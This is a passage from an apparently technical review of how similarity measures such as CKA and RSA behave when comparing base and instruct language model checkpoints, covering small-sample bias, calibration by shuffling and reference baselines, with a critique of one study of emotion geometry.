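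P is the participation ratio, a common estimate of how many directions a representation effectively uses. In the example with one large component, P is about 3.9, so a CKA of 0.999 rules out losing any component with more than 2.3% of the variance. If 100 components held 1% each, P would be 100 and the limit would fall to 0.45%, so the same score would rule out the loss of any single component. A published CKA value is therefore much easier to interpret if the researcher also reports P, or at least the share of variance in the first few components.

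This algebra does not automatically apply to RSA. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, confirmed that RSA on Euclidean distances is equivalent to CKA if the RDMs are centred and compared by cosine. The more common versions, which skip this centring, could score high when CKA was low, and vice versa. Pearson correlation still gives most weight to distances far from the average, so a dominant direction can determine that score too. Spearman correlation limits this effect, as in the four-text example.

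### Moving every input by the same vector costs nothing

CKA centres the data, so it stays at exactly 1 if training only adds the same vector b to the activations of every input. This shift also leaves the Euclidean distances between inputs unchanged, because (xᵢ + b) − (xⱼ + b) = xᵢ − xⱼ. More generally, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) state in *From Plato to Aristotle* that linear CKA depends only on these distances, up to a common scale factor, so any change that preserves them also preserves the score.

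CKA subtracts the mean activation over the test set, but the model's later layers receive activations with the mean included. Suppose a later layer makes the model refuse whenever a certain coordinate is positive. Lowering this coordinate by a fixed amount on every input could stop all refusals while leaving CKA at 1. A researcher can easily detect such a shift by comparing the change in mean activation after training with the typical spread of activations across inputs.

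Whether CKA detects a shift that affects only some kinds of input depends on the texts used. In the earlier four-text example, adding 4 to the second coordinate of all the texts leaves CKA at 1, while adding it to the cooking texts alone lowers CKA to 0.977. CKA computed on only the cooking texts would still be 1. So if post-training moves all harmful requests by the same vector, CKA cannot detect the shift on a test set of only harmful requests, but it can on one that also includes ordinary requests.

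### A few very large coordinates can dominate the score

The variance in language model activations is often very uneven. In many models, a few coordinates take far larger values than the rest. Researchers call these coordinates rogue dimensions when they dominate the cosine similarity between ordinary tokens. They use the term massive activations for extreme values that appear at only a few tokens, often including the first, and that depend little on the text's content.

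The effect on CKA depends on whether the large value differs between rows. If each row is the last token of a text and one coordinate is always close to 1,000, centring removes it. If each row is a single token and the coordinate is large at only some tokens, it can determine most of the score. Suppose there are 200 texts of 100 tokens each, and one coordinate is 1,000 at the first token of each text and 0 elsewhere, which gives it a variance of 9,900. Suppose also that the other 4,095 coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 each. If training replaced all 4,095 with unrelated noise of the same variance, CKA would still be above 0.9999, even though the noise would make up 29% of the total variance.

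Averaging over the tokens of each text does not fully solve the problem. The same value of 1,000 contributes 20 to the average of a 50-token text but only 5 to that of a 200-token text, so the coordinate now varies with text length. With equal numbers of both lengths, its variance is about 56. If the rest of the representation consisted of 100 directions with a variance of 1, replacing all of them with noise would still leave CKA at about 0.97, mainly because the text lengths are the same for both checkpoints.

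These invented cases do not show that large coordinates produced any particular published score. In *PRISM*, which averages over tokens, CKA between the base and mid-trained versions of one model fell to 0.41 at one layer, so a shared effect of text length was not keeping scores near 1 there. Researchers can check for the problem directly by leaving out the first token or recomputing the score without the largest coordinates.

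Anisotropy, the tendency of all activation vectors to point the same way, often comes from a large average vector that every input shares. Centring removes this average, so this kind of anisotropy does not inflate ordinary CKA, but it would strongly inflate a version without centring. Suppose two unrelated models each have pairwise cosines that average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a large set of inputs, the cosine between their uncentred matrices of pairwise cosines would be about 0.64/0.65, or 0.985, even if the entries of the two matrices were uncorrelated.

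### Tests that delete or replace components

Ding and colleagues tested whether similarity measures respond to the loss of useful information. They took activations from BERT, an early language model with 768 coordinates per layer, and deleted the principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear classifier on what remained to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They counted a change as large if the measured distance exceeded the average distance between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds.

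At the last layer, CKA passed the threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted, leaving about 23. By then, the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance passed its threshold with about 85% of the components deleted and accuracy at 70%. PWCCA, a measure based on canonical correlation analysis, passed with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%.

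The threshold is high for related checkpoints, which normally differ much less than models trained from separate seeds. A researcher comparing a base model with its instruct version could choose a smaller reference change, which CKA would exceed after fewer deletions. Training also does not normally delete components in order, starting with the smallest. But the experiment confirms on real activations that directions that barely affect CKA can hold information that a classifier uses.

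Ding and colleagues then checked how well each measure ranks models by their differences in behaviour. They chose the most accurate model or layer in each collection as a reference, and correlated the others' distance from it with how much less accurate they were. The table gives Spearman correlations for the language models.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
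| Pretraining seed and layer | Question answering (classifier) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Film reviews (classifier) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Film reviews (classifier) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading inference problems | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both seeds | Problems with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
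| Both seeds | Problems with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA was the best measure for differences between layers and the worst for deleted components. The row for fine-tuning seeds, which comes closest to a comparison of related checkpoints, covers 100 models fine-tuned from the same BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy was similar on ordinary problems but ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on a set where judging by shared words gives the wrong answer. CKA ranked these models less well than the other two measures did, but its correlation of 0.46 is still well above zero, even though the activations came from ordinary sentences rather than the misleading ones. Because rank correlation depends only on order, this result shows that differences in CKA can be informative even if the scores are close together.

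Cloos and colleagues isolated the effect of a single component. They took five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains, replaced one principal component at a time with random noise of the same variance, and compared the result with the original. For CKA and NBS, they derived

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

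The measured scores followed both formulas closely. The CKA formula for replacing a component with noise of the same variance has no square root, unlike the one for deleting a component, because the noise adds a new pattern as well as removing the old one. Replacing a direction that holds 1% of the variance therefore lowers CKA about twice as much as deleting it, but CKA in the example with one large component would still be 0.9996. The formula is exact in the four-text example, where the new second coordinate had the same variance as the old one and no correlation with it, and CKA was 36²/(36² + 4²) = 0.988.

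They also started with random numbers and adjusted them to raise their similarity to the recordings. Maximising CKA reproduced the high-variance components early, but the low-variance ones only once the score was very high. Maximising angular Procrustes similarity, which converts the angle after the best rotation into a score from 0 to 1, reproduced the low-variance components much earlier. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots, and a classifier could tell from the recordings which was relevant. A classifier could not do this as accurately from artificial data whose CKA with the recordings was near 1.

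No single score marked the point at which the task information appeared. With angular Procrustes, it appeared at a score of about 0.5 in one dataset but only above 0.8 in another. Artificial data optimised for a score may reach it through weaknesses in the measure that would never matter in ordinary training, and Cloos and colleagues note that their method mixes the effects of the measure and the optimiser. But random data with the same variances as the recordings gave nearly the same curves, which suggests that the distribution of variance, more than anything specific to brains, determines which components CKA captures.

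### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can also change a lot when a network's behaviour hardly changes, though in most of their examples the score falls. They generated two separate clouds of 10,000 points each in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cloud as a block. Distances within each cloud stayed the same and the clouds remained separate, but CKA between the original and altered data fell below 0.2. In an image classifier, they moved some of the activations of 10,000 images in a direction that did not affect how a linear classifier sorted them. CKA dropped to nearly 0, while one classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activations far enough also lowered CKA drastically.

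A large block shift creates a new direction with enormous variance. As the shift grows, CKA approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{P}$$

where ρ is the fraction of inputs in one of the two groups, x̄_S is that group's average position in the original data, the denominator is the average squared length of all the centred vectors, and P is the participation ratio. In effect, CKA then measures only how strongly the original representation already separated the two groups. The cause is the same as for scores that stay near 1. If both checkpoints share a dominant direction, CKA is high whatever happens elsewhere, and if only one has it, CKA is low even if everything else is identical.

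Outliers can also raise scores in networks that nobody has manipulated. Earlier work reviewed by Davari and colleagues found that a few dominant images caused the high CKA between the later layers of very large image classifiers.

Davari and colleagues also retrained an image classifier to produce whatever CKA values they chose between its layers, while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The classifier's accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they maximised CKA between all the layers, and 85.4% after they minimised it. They also arranged the grid of scores to look like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network with maximised scores, they found that retraining had moved part of one image class far away from everything else, as the formula for block shifts would suggest.

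This experiment compared layers within one network rather than two checkpoints, and it deliberately changed the scores. It shows that CKA and accuracy need not change together, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues write that they do not intend to cast doubt on linear CKA, and that some of these transformations may never arise in many applications. They advise the most caution when a researcher does not know or control how a model was trained, as with openly released pretrained models. This applies to many comparisons of base and instruct models.

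Research on connecting networks reaches a similar conclusion. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), a small added layer converts one network's activations into a form that the later layers of another can use. Some of these added layers worked very well, although CKA between the converted activations and the ones they replaced was much lower. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also reports that a variant of CKA can differ considerably from similarity measured through such layers.

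### CKA does what its designers intended

CKA is insensitive to low-variance directions by design. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that could match the layers of networks trained from different random seeds. These networks differ in many low-variance directions that have little to do with the task. A measure that weighted every direction equally would mostly reflect those differences. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used linear CKA for this reason and noted that it reliably finds the corresponding layers where several other measures fail.

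Ding and colleagues' experiments support this defence. In two copies of BERT from different seeds, CKA placed layer 7 of one copy closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. PWCCA, which had responded earliest to deleted components, placed the two versions of layer 7 further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. When a measure reacts to every small change, it is hard to use it to separate important changes from noise.

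Some researchers want a measure that ignores small distortions. *POUR* (2025), which presents a method for making a model forget part of what it has learned, proves that stretching the coordinates slightly has little effect on CKA, and treats this as an advantage. CKA does respond to larger amounts of noise. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations lowers their CKA to at most roughly √(k/n), where k is the dimension of the representation and n is the number of inputs. A high score therefore shows that the dominant directions really are similar, unless it comes from using too few inputs, a problem that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses.

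CKA gives small directions almost no weight, which is harder to defend for related checkpoints than for networks trained from different seeds. An instruct model starts with its base model's small directions as well as its large ones, so CKA has no differences from random starting points to filter out. Any change in a small direction comes from the later training, although some of these changes will still be incidental.

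### Partial remedies and their costs

Several alternatives make small changes more visible. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which one component holds half the variance, fifty hold 1% each, and training deletes one of the fifty.

| Measure | Score after losing 1% of the variance |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9998 |
| Angular CKA | 0.987 |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.936 |
| CKA without the largest component | 0.990 |
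| CKA after whitening | 0.990 |

Angular CKA replaces the cosine with the angle, usually reported as one minus the angle divided by 90 degrees. This spreads out scores near 1 but adds no information. It ranks pairs of models in the same order and still weights each direction by the square of its variance. It also magnifies rounding errors, since the difference between 0.9998 and 1 becomes more than a degree.

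Procrustes distance gives low-variance directions more weight than CKA does. Cloos and colleagues found in one of their datasets that a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse, so Procrustes is the stricter test of a claim that little has changed. However, it also reacts more strongly to incidental differences. In the comparison of BERT seeds, it could tell layers apart only when they were four or five layers apart. Like CKA, Procrustes ignores rotations, but a researcher comparing related checkpoints can skip the rotation step and measure the difference between the activations directly.

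Removing the largest components, or a few coordinates with extreme values, stops them from dominating the score. But the result depends on how many the researcher removes, and the removed part may contain the change of interest. If the researcher removes each checkpoint's own largest components, the removed directions may also differ between the two models. Reporting the score with and without the removed part, and how much that part changed, avoids hiding a large difference there.

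Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. A direction that had a millionth of the largest one's variance then influences the score just as much, even if it contains only noise. With fewer inputs than coordinates, whitening also normally makes the score exactly 1 for any pair of models, a problem Kornblith and colleagues found in older methods. A researcher can avoid this by using many more inputs than coordinates, or by whitening only a limited number of leading components, though the second option again leaves the smallest directions out of the comparison.

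## What shuffled inputs and small samples can show

Two unrelated representations rarely score 0 on linear CKA. With few texts and many coordinates, the usual formula can give a score above 0.9 for two sets of pure noise.

### How noise can score 0.98

Suppose every entry of X and Y is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, so that nothing connects the two matrices. Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix K is the squared length of one row. This is a sum of d squares, so it is close to d. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two unrelated rows, which averages 0 and has a variance of d. K has n diagonal entries and about n² others, so

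$$\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2 \approx nd^2+n^2d = nd(n+d)$$

The same holds for L. In the numerator of CKA, the off-diagonal products average out to about 0 because their signs are unrelated. The diagonal products cannot cancel, because all n of them are close to d². This gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 100 texts and 4,096 coordinates, the score for noise is 4,096/4,196, or 0.98. Almost all of it comes from the diagonal, which compares each text with itself and so doesn't show how the models arrange different texts. Lowering the score below 0.05 with the same number of coordinates would take about 78,000 texts.

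The diagonal also inflates scores between representations that are partly related. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, construct two representations that share some of their signal, and prove that their CKA approaches 1 as the width grows if the number of inputs stays fixed. If c is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give, the calculation above extends to

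$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d+cn}{d+n}$$

With 100 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, the score ranges from 0.976 for unrelated representations to 1 for identical ones. A pair halfway between, with c = 0.5, scores 0.988 and so looks nearly identical.

### Why real activations usually have a lower floor

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and this lowers the score that unrelated data would get. Shi and colleagues give the exact average of linear CKA over all possible shuffles of the pairing between X and Y:

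$$\text{average shuffled CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{P_X P_Y}}{n-1}$$

P_X and P_Y are the participation ratios of the two representations, calculated on the n inputs in the test. For the noise above, each is about (n − 1)d/(n + d), which again gives d/(n + d). In the earlier example where one component holds half the variance, P is only 3.9, so the average shuffled score with 200 texts is 0.02.

An observed score also sets an upper limit on this floor. If the floor is f, no pairing of the inputs can score below 2f − 1, because a high floor means both Gram matrices are close to multiples of the same matrix (the centred identity). With 200 texts and 4,096 coordinates, noise would have a floor of 0.95, and every score would be at least 0.91. *PRISM* used 200 texts and found a score as low as 0.71 for LLaMA-3.1, which also has 4,096 coordinates, so the floor there was at most about 0.86 and may have been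 far lower. A researcher who has the activations can calculate the floor directly, ideally for each layer, since the participation ratio may change between layers.

### The debiased estimator

Debiased CKA removes the problem at its source by setting the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero. Ordinary centring would mix the diagonal back in, so the method also centres the remaining entries differently. For i ≠ j,

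$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}K_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}K_{kl}$$

where all the sums leave out the diagonal. The score is the cosine between the adjusted matrices. It can fall slightly below 0.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* tests the estimator on pairs of random matrices with 1,024 rows each. The first matrix always has 1,024 columns, and the second has between 10 and 250,000. Debiased CKA stays near 0. Ordinary CKA rises as the second matrix widens, from about 0.07 to 0.71 according to the approximation the paper quotes. It levels off there because the first matrix's width is fixed, and it could approach 1 only if both matrices widened.

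The same paper compares image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the pictures lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for functional MRI and did not change it for magnetoencephalography. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly paired MRI data. Only the debiased scores showed the expected pattern, in which early visual areas match early layers of the classifier and later areas match later layers.

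The paper suggests that the shuffled scores are high because ordinary CKA is sensitive to general features of brain recordings, such as a typical response to seeing any picture. A simpler explanation follows from the formula from Shi and colleagues, in which the average shuffled score depends only on the number of pictures and the two participation ratios.

The next table shows how the number of inputs, n, affects both versions of CKA. The middle columns give ordinary CKA for independent noise spread evenly over 4,096 directions or over 50. The last column gives the standard deviation of debiased CKA over shuffles, which Shi and colleagues derive as √(2/(n(n − 3))). Debiased CKA averages exactly 0 over shuffles.

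| Inputs | Ordinary CKA, 4,096 directions | Ordinary CKA, 50 directions | Debiased CKA, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.995 | 0.704 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.976 | 0.333 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.804 | 0.048 | 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | 0.291 | 0.005 | 0.00014 |

Ordinary CKA is therefore a poor choice for a set of 21 concepts like Jeong's, even if the representation has only 50 effective directions.

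Debiased CKA can also be too low when a researcher records only a sample of each system's neurons, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. Two perfectly aligned populations with 100 effective dimensions would score about 0.5 if the researcher recorded 100 neurons from each. This problem mainly affects brain recordings, since anyone with a model's weights can read every coordinate.

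### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum:

1. Calculate the score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, leave X alone, and calculate the score again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Pool the observed score with the shuffled ones and sort them. The critical value τ is the score 95% of the way up the list, which is the 191st of 201.
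4. Rescale the observed score so that τ becomes 0 and 1 stays 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

In the example with 100 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, τ is about 0.976, so a raw score of 0.988 becomes 0.5. The procedure also gives a p-value, the share of pooled scores at least as high as the observed one. With 200 shuffles, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

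The correction matters more for some measures than for others. Two unrelated representations share on average k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours, regardless of the representations' width. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. The average RSA score on shuffled inputs is also near 0, because RSA leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the average distance.

Shuffling is valid only if the rows are interchangeable when the two models are unrelated. Tokens from one text are not interchangeable with tokens from another, and the same is true of paraphrases of different passages. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that keep such groups intact. A study with one row per token should therefore shuffle whole texts rather than single tokens.

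Choosing the best-matching pair of layers can also inflate similarity scores. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is likely to be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated models with between 2 and 128 layers, and the highest raw CKA rose with depth. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum did not fully correct this. They instead apply the same shuffle to every layer, record the highest score from each shuffle, and compare the observed maximum with those maxima. Studies of related checkpoints usually compare each layer with the same layer of the other model, so they avoid this problem unless they report only the best layer.

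### What calibration did to claims of convergence

Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the 2024 claim that neural networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if some process images and others text. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images, and for each pair took the highest score across all combinations of layers. They correlated these scores with the language model's capability.

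| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA, 10 neighbours | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The global measures lost much or all of their trend, while the neighbourhood measures kept it. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to one another but not on the distances between them, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A comparison of video models with language models showed the same pattern.

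Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating the maximum over layers can remove the trend. The critical value depends on the pair of layers with the highest effective dimension, which need not be the pair where the two models are most alike. If the critical value rises faster with model size than the best score does, the calibrated score falls. For three sizes of LLaMA-1, calibration changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four model families they tested. Some of these families have only three sizes, too few to establish a trend, but the result leaves global convergence an open question.

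The two papers' results for debiased CKA also differ. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, calibration moved the trend by at most 0.06. With 1,024 inputs, shuffled debiased scores lie very close to 0, so calibration should barely change any score. The fall from 0.65 to −0.01 is therefore hard to explain, although the papers measure the trend differently.

Differences in width can distort comparisons between model families. If a researcher compares the base-instruct score of a model with 1,152 coordinates with that of a model with 4,096, the difference in width can make training appear to have changed one model's representations less than the other's. Width cannot have this effect when the researcher compares stages of training at the same layer of one model, because the base and instruct versions have the same width and depth.

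### Related checkpoints pass the shuffling test too easily

A permutation null represents two models with no relation. In the study by Gröger and colleagues, all 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model scored significantly above it, most with the lowest p-value possible with 500 shuffles. Since an image model and a text model that share neither weights nor training data format can score above this null, a base model and its instruct version will do so almost regardless of what post-training changed.

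In the earlier example, deleting half the variance left CKA at 0.990. With 200 texts, the critical value would be only about 0.02, so the calibrated score would still be 0.990 and the p-value would be as low as possible. The test would correctly show that the checkpoints are related, but it could not show that training had changed little.

The critical value, τ, still helps interpret a score near 1. Calibration divides the distance between the score and 1 by 1 − τ. A raw score of 0.999 hardly changes if τ is 0.02, but it drops to 0.98 if τ is 0.95, because the distance grows twentyfold. A low critical value therefore shows that small-sample bias did not produce the high score.

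### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Shuffling the inputs breaks every correspondence between the two models' activations, including any that is unrelated to what either model has learned. For example, two nearly identical pictures will produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, even an untrained one. This similarity between inputs raises the score when inputs are correctly paired but not when they are shuffled, so neither calibration nor debiasing removes its effect.

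In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding different heavy noise to all the weights of an image classifier. On 20 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while the original classifier and a fine-tuned version of it scored only 0.95. The random networks scored higher even though the noise had erased most of what the classifier had learned.

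To correct for this, Cui and colleagues calculate a third Gram matrix K⁰ from the raw inputs, find the multiple of it that best fits each model's Gram matrix, and subtract it:

$$K' = K-\alpha K^0,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}K^0_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

They then removed any negative eigenvalues that the subtraction created and applied CKA to what remained. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair's to 0.72, which reversed their order. Small-sample bias may have inflated the original 0.99, because it was computed from only 20 images with the ordinary CKA formula.

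Cui and colleagues avoid that weakness in a larger experiment on the CIFAR-10 test images. They compared one classifier trained on ImageNet with each of 50 trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many pairs scored above the range for random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, no pairs did under ordinary CKA when the random networks were made by adding noise, and 28% did when they were made by shuffling weights. Under the corrected version, all 50 pairs scored above the range in both cases. In the last two blocks, no pairs did under either version. The correction helps mainly in early layers, where activations still resemble the inputs.

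In another experiment, they fine-tuned the language model XLM-RoBERTa separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian sentence pairs, and measured how far each version had moved from the pretrained model. They expected less similarity for languages that a classifier could more easily tell apart from English. The rank correlation with this expectation was −0.36 for ordinary CKA and 0.92 for the corrected version. The expectation is questionable because XLM-RoBERTa had already learned many languages in pretraining, but the result shows that the correction can reverse the order in which CKA ranks several fine-tunes of one model.

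In an apparently conflicting result, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero when they passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks. But their inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no groups of similar items for the networks to preserve. Texts about medicine and cooking form such groups, and a base and an instruct model would share them even if post-training had replaced much of what pretraining taught. Subtracting the input similarity removes this part of the score and leaves structure that the base model learned and passed on, though it may also remove learned structure that happens to match the inputs.

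### How uncertain is the score?

An RDM contains much less independent information than its number of distances suggests. Each of Jeong's 21 emotions appears in 20 of the 210 distances, so if the passages chosen for "anger" are unusual, all 20 of its distances shift together. Cui and colleagues note that errors might be correlated between pairs that share an item. Their Durbin-Watson test found no sign of this, but it checks only for correlation between successive entries in a list, so it could miss much of the dependence.

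Treating the distances in an RDM as independent can make a result look far more certain than it is. Jeong's correlation of 0.81 between two unrelated models would have a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.85 if the 210 distances were independent observations, but about 0.58 to 0.92 with 21 independent observations. Neither calculation is correct for an RDM, but together they illustrate how much the interval depends on the independence assumption.

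A bootstrap can avoid assuming that the distances are independent by resampling emotions instead of distances. The researcher draws 21 emotions at random with replacement, takes the matching rows and columns from both RDMs, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this many times. An emotion drawn twice has a distance of 0 from its own copy in both models, which would artificially raise the correlation, so the researcher should leave such pairs out. Significance tests should likewise shuffle the emotion labels, because shuffling the 210 distances separately would destroy the dependence between them and could make the null distribution too narrow.

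What to resample depends on the claim. If the claim is about emotion concepts in general, the 21 emotions are a sample, and the bootstrap should resample emotions. If the claim is only about these 21, they are fixed, and the uncertainty comes from the passages behind each average. The bootstrap should then resample passages within each emotion and recompute the vectors.

For CKA, duplicate inputs cause the same problem as large diagonal entries, so it is safer to draw subsets without replacement. *PRISM* used such subsets, each containing half of its texts, and reported a standard deviation of at most 0.0001. For a simple average, the spread between random halves of a sample is about equal to the standard error of the whole sample, so *PRISM*'s figure is a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty due to the choice of texts.

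Such a narrow interval shows that the score is stable across texts of the same kind, not that the change was small. The lowest score *PRISM* reports across reinforcement learning is 0.9993, and a range of 0.0001 either side of it corresponds to a change of 3.5% to 4.0% in the Gram matrix. Testing more texts would narrow this range but would not make the change smaller. The interval also describes only one training run, and repeating the reinforcement learning with a different random seed could produce a checkpoint whose score lies well outside it.

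## Comparison with unrelated seeds and other model families

Two models trained separately from scratch can still have a similarity score well above that of shuffled data, because both learned from similar text. To find out how much of the similarity between a base model and its instruct version comes from their shared origin, a researcher needs scores for pairs of models that were trained separately.

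### What each reference keeps the same

A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. Training the same architecture on the same data with a new seed gives a model with different starting weights and usually a different order of training examples. If two models trained from different seeds have a similarity score of 0.90 on a set of texts, then a score of 0.90 between a base model and its instruct version on those texts could have arisen without any shared weights.

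Retraining a large model from a different seed costs about as much as training it the first time, so researchers usually use models from other families instead. These models differ from the original in many ways at once, so researchers cannot tell from the similarity score which differences mattered.

| Reference | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed | Architecture, training data, training recipe | Starting weights, usually data order |
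| Another corpus | Architecture, training recipe | Starting weights, training data |
| Another family | The test inputs, the broad transformer design, probably some of the training text | Nearly everything else |
| Untrained networks | The test inputs, architecture | Starting weights, with no training at all |

The relative change puts an observed score s on a scale set by the reference score:

$$\text{relative change}=\frac{1-s_{\text{observed}}}{1-s_{\text{reference}}}$$

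The relative change divides the distance between a base model and its instruct version by the distance between two reference models. It is 0% when the base and instruct models have a similarity score of 1, and 100% when they are as far apart as the reference models. Both distances must use the same similarity measure, texts and choice of layers. Models from different families usually differ more than models trained from different seeds, so using other families as the reference makes the denominator larger and the relative change likely smaller.

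### Twenty-one emotions in twelve models

Jeong uses one procedure to produce both base-instruct scores and reference scores for model families. The study covers base and instruct versions of six models and analyzes each at its own "best layer", where the 21 emotion vectors have the lowest average cosine with one another. Jeong calls five of the models mature and treats the sixth, Gemma-3 1B, separately.

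The five mature instruct models form ten pairs, whose RSA scores (Spearman) range from 0.742 to 0.919, with a mean of 0.834. The table uses this mean as the reference.

| Model | Base-instruct RSA | Relative change | Share of the reference angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.985 | 9% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.975 | 15% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.950 | 30% | 54% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.922 | 47% | 68% |
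| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.918 | 49% | 70% |

The last column is included because RSA, like CKA, is the cosine of an angle, so one minus the score grows roughly with the square of that angle. Mistral's score of 0.985 corresponds to 9.9 degrees, and the reference score of 0.834 to 33.5 degrees. A relative change of 9% therefore means that the ranking of distances rotated by almost a third of the typical angle between families.

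Jeong's phrase "negligible RLHF-induced geometric change" describes Mistral better than Llama 3.2 or SmolLM2, where post-training produced about half the difference found between separately developed models. Jeong argues elsewhere that the architectures agree because the differences between them are comparable to the noise between base and instruct versions. But if the two are comparable, post-training has a negligible effect only if changing the architecture, training data and developer does too.

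SmolLM2's figure may overstate the effect of post-training, because the vectors came from layer 13 of the base model but layer 11 of the instruct model. For each of the other four models, the vectors came from the same layer in both versions. Software differences are not a plausible cause of the larger changes, since extracting the vectors of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with two libraries gave RDMs that correlated at 0.99999.

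The paper gives the mean of the five base-instruct correlations as 0.927, but the values it lists average 0.950. Correcting the mean lowers the implied relative change from 44% to 30%.

The scores are also uncertain because they are based on only 21 emotions. If the emotions are treated as independent observations, the 95% interval for Llama 3.2's score of 0.918 is roughly 0.81 to 0.97, which includes the reference score of 0.834. A bootstrap over emotions that recalculated both the observed and reference scores for each resample would give an interval for the relative change.

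The percentages also depend on the choice of reference models. Adding the five pairs that include Gemma's instruct version lowers the mean to 0.748, which reduces the relative change to about 6% for Mistral and a third for Llama 3.2. Jeong leaves Gemma out because both of its versions exceed the study's limit for reliable comparisons.

Jeong also claims that the correlations between families would be unusually high even for repeated runs of one model with different seeds. The study includes no second seed of any model, so it cannot support this claim. A comparison between seeds could also change the conclusion. If two seeds of Llama 3.2 3B correlated at 0.90, the model's relative change would be 82%. If they correlated at 0.95, it would be 164%, meaning that post-training had moved the emotion geometry further than retraining from new random weights would.

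Jeong's argument about behaviour relies on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, which had opposite results on the compliance test and correlate at 0.813. Jeong describes this correlation as slightly above the average for mature models, but it is slightly below the mean of 0.834. This correction removes one reason for calling the two geometries nearly identical, though one pair is too little evidence to link the lower correlation to behaviour.

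### Llama 3.2 3B comes from Llama 3.1 8B

The instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B have the highest score among the ten pairs, 0.919. Jeong reads this as a sign that a family keeps its identity across model sizes, but the two models are more closely related than Jeong suggests by describing them as products of different data mixtures and training periods.

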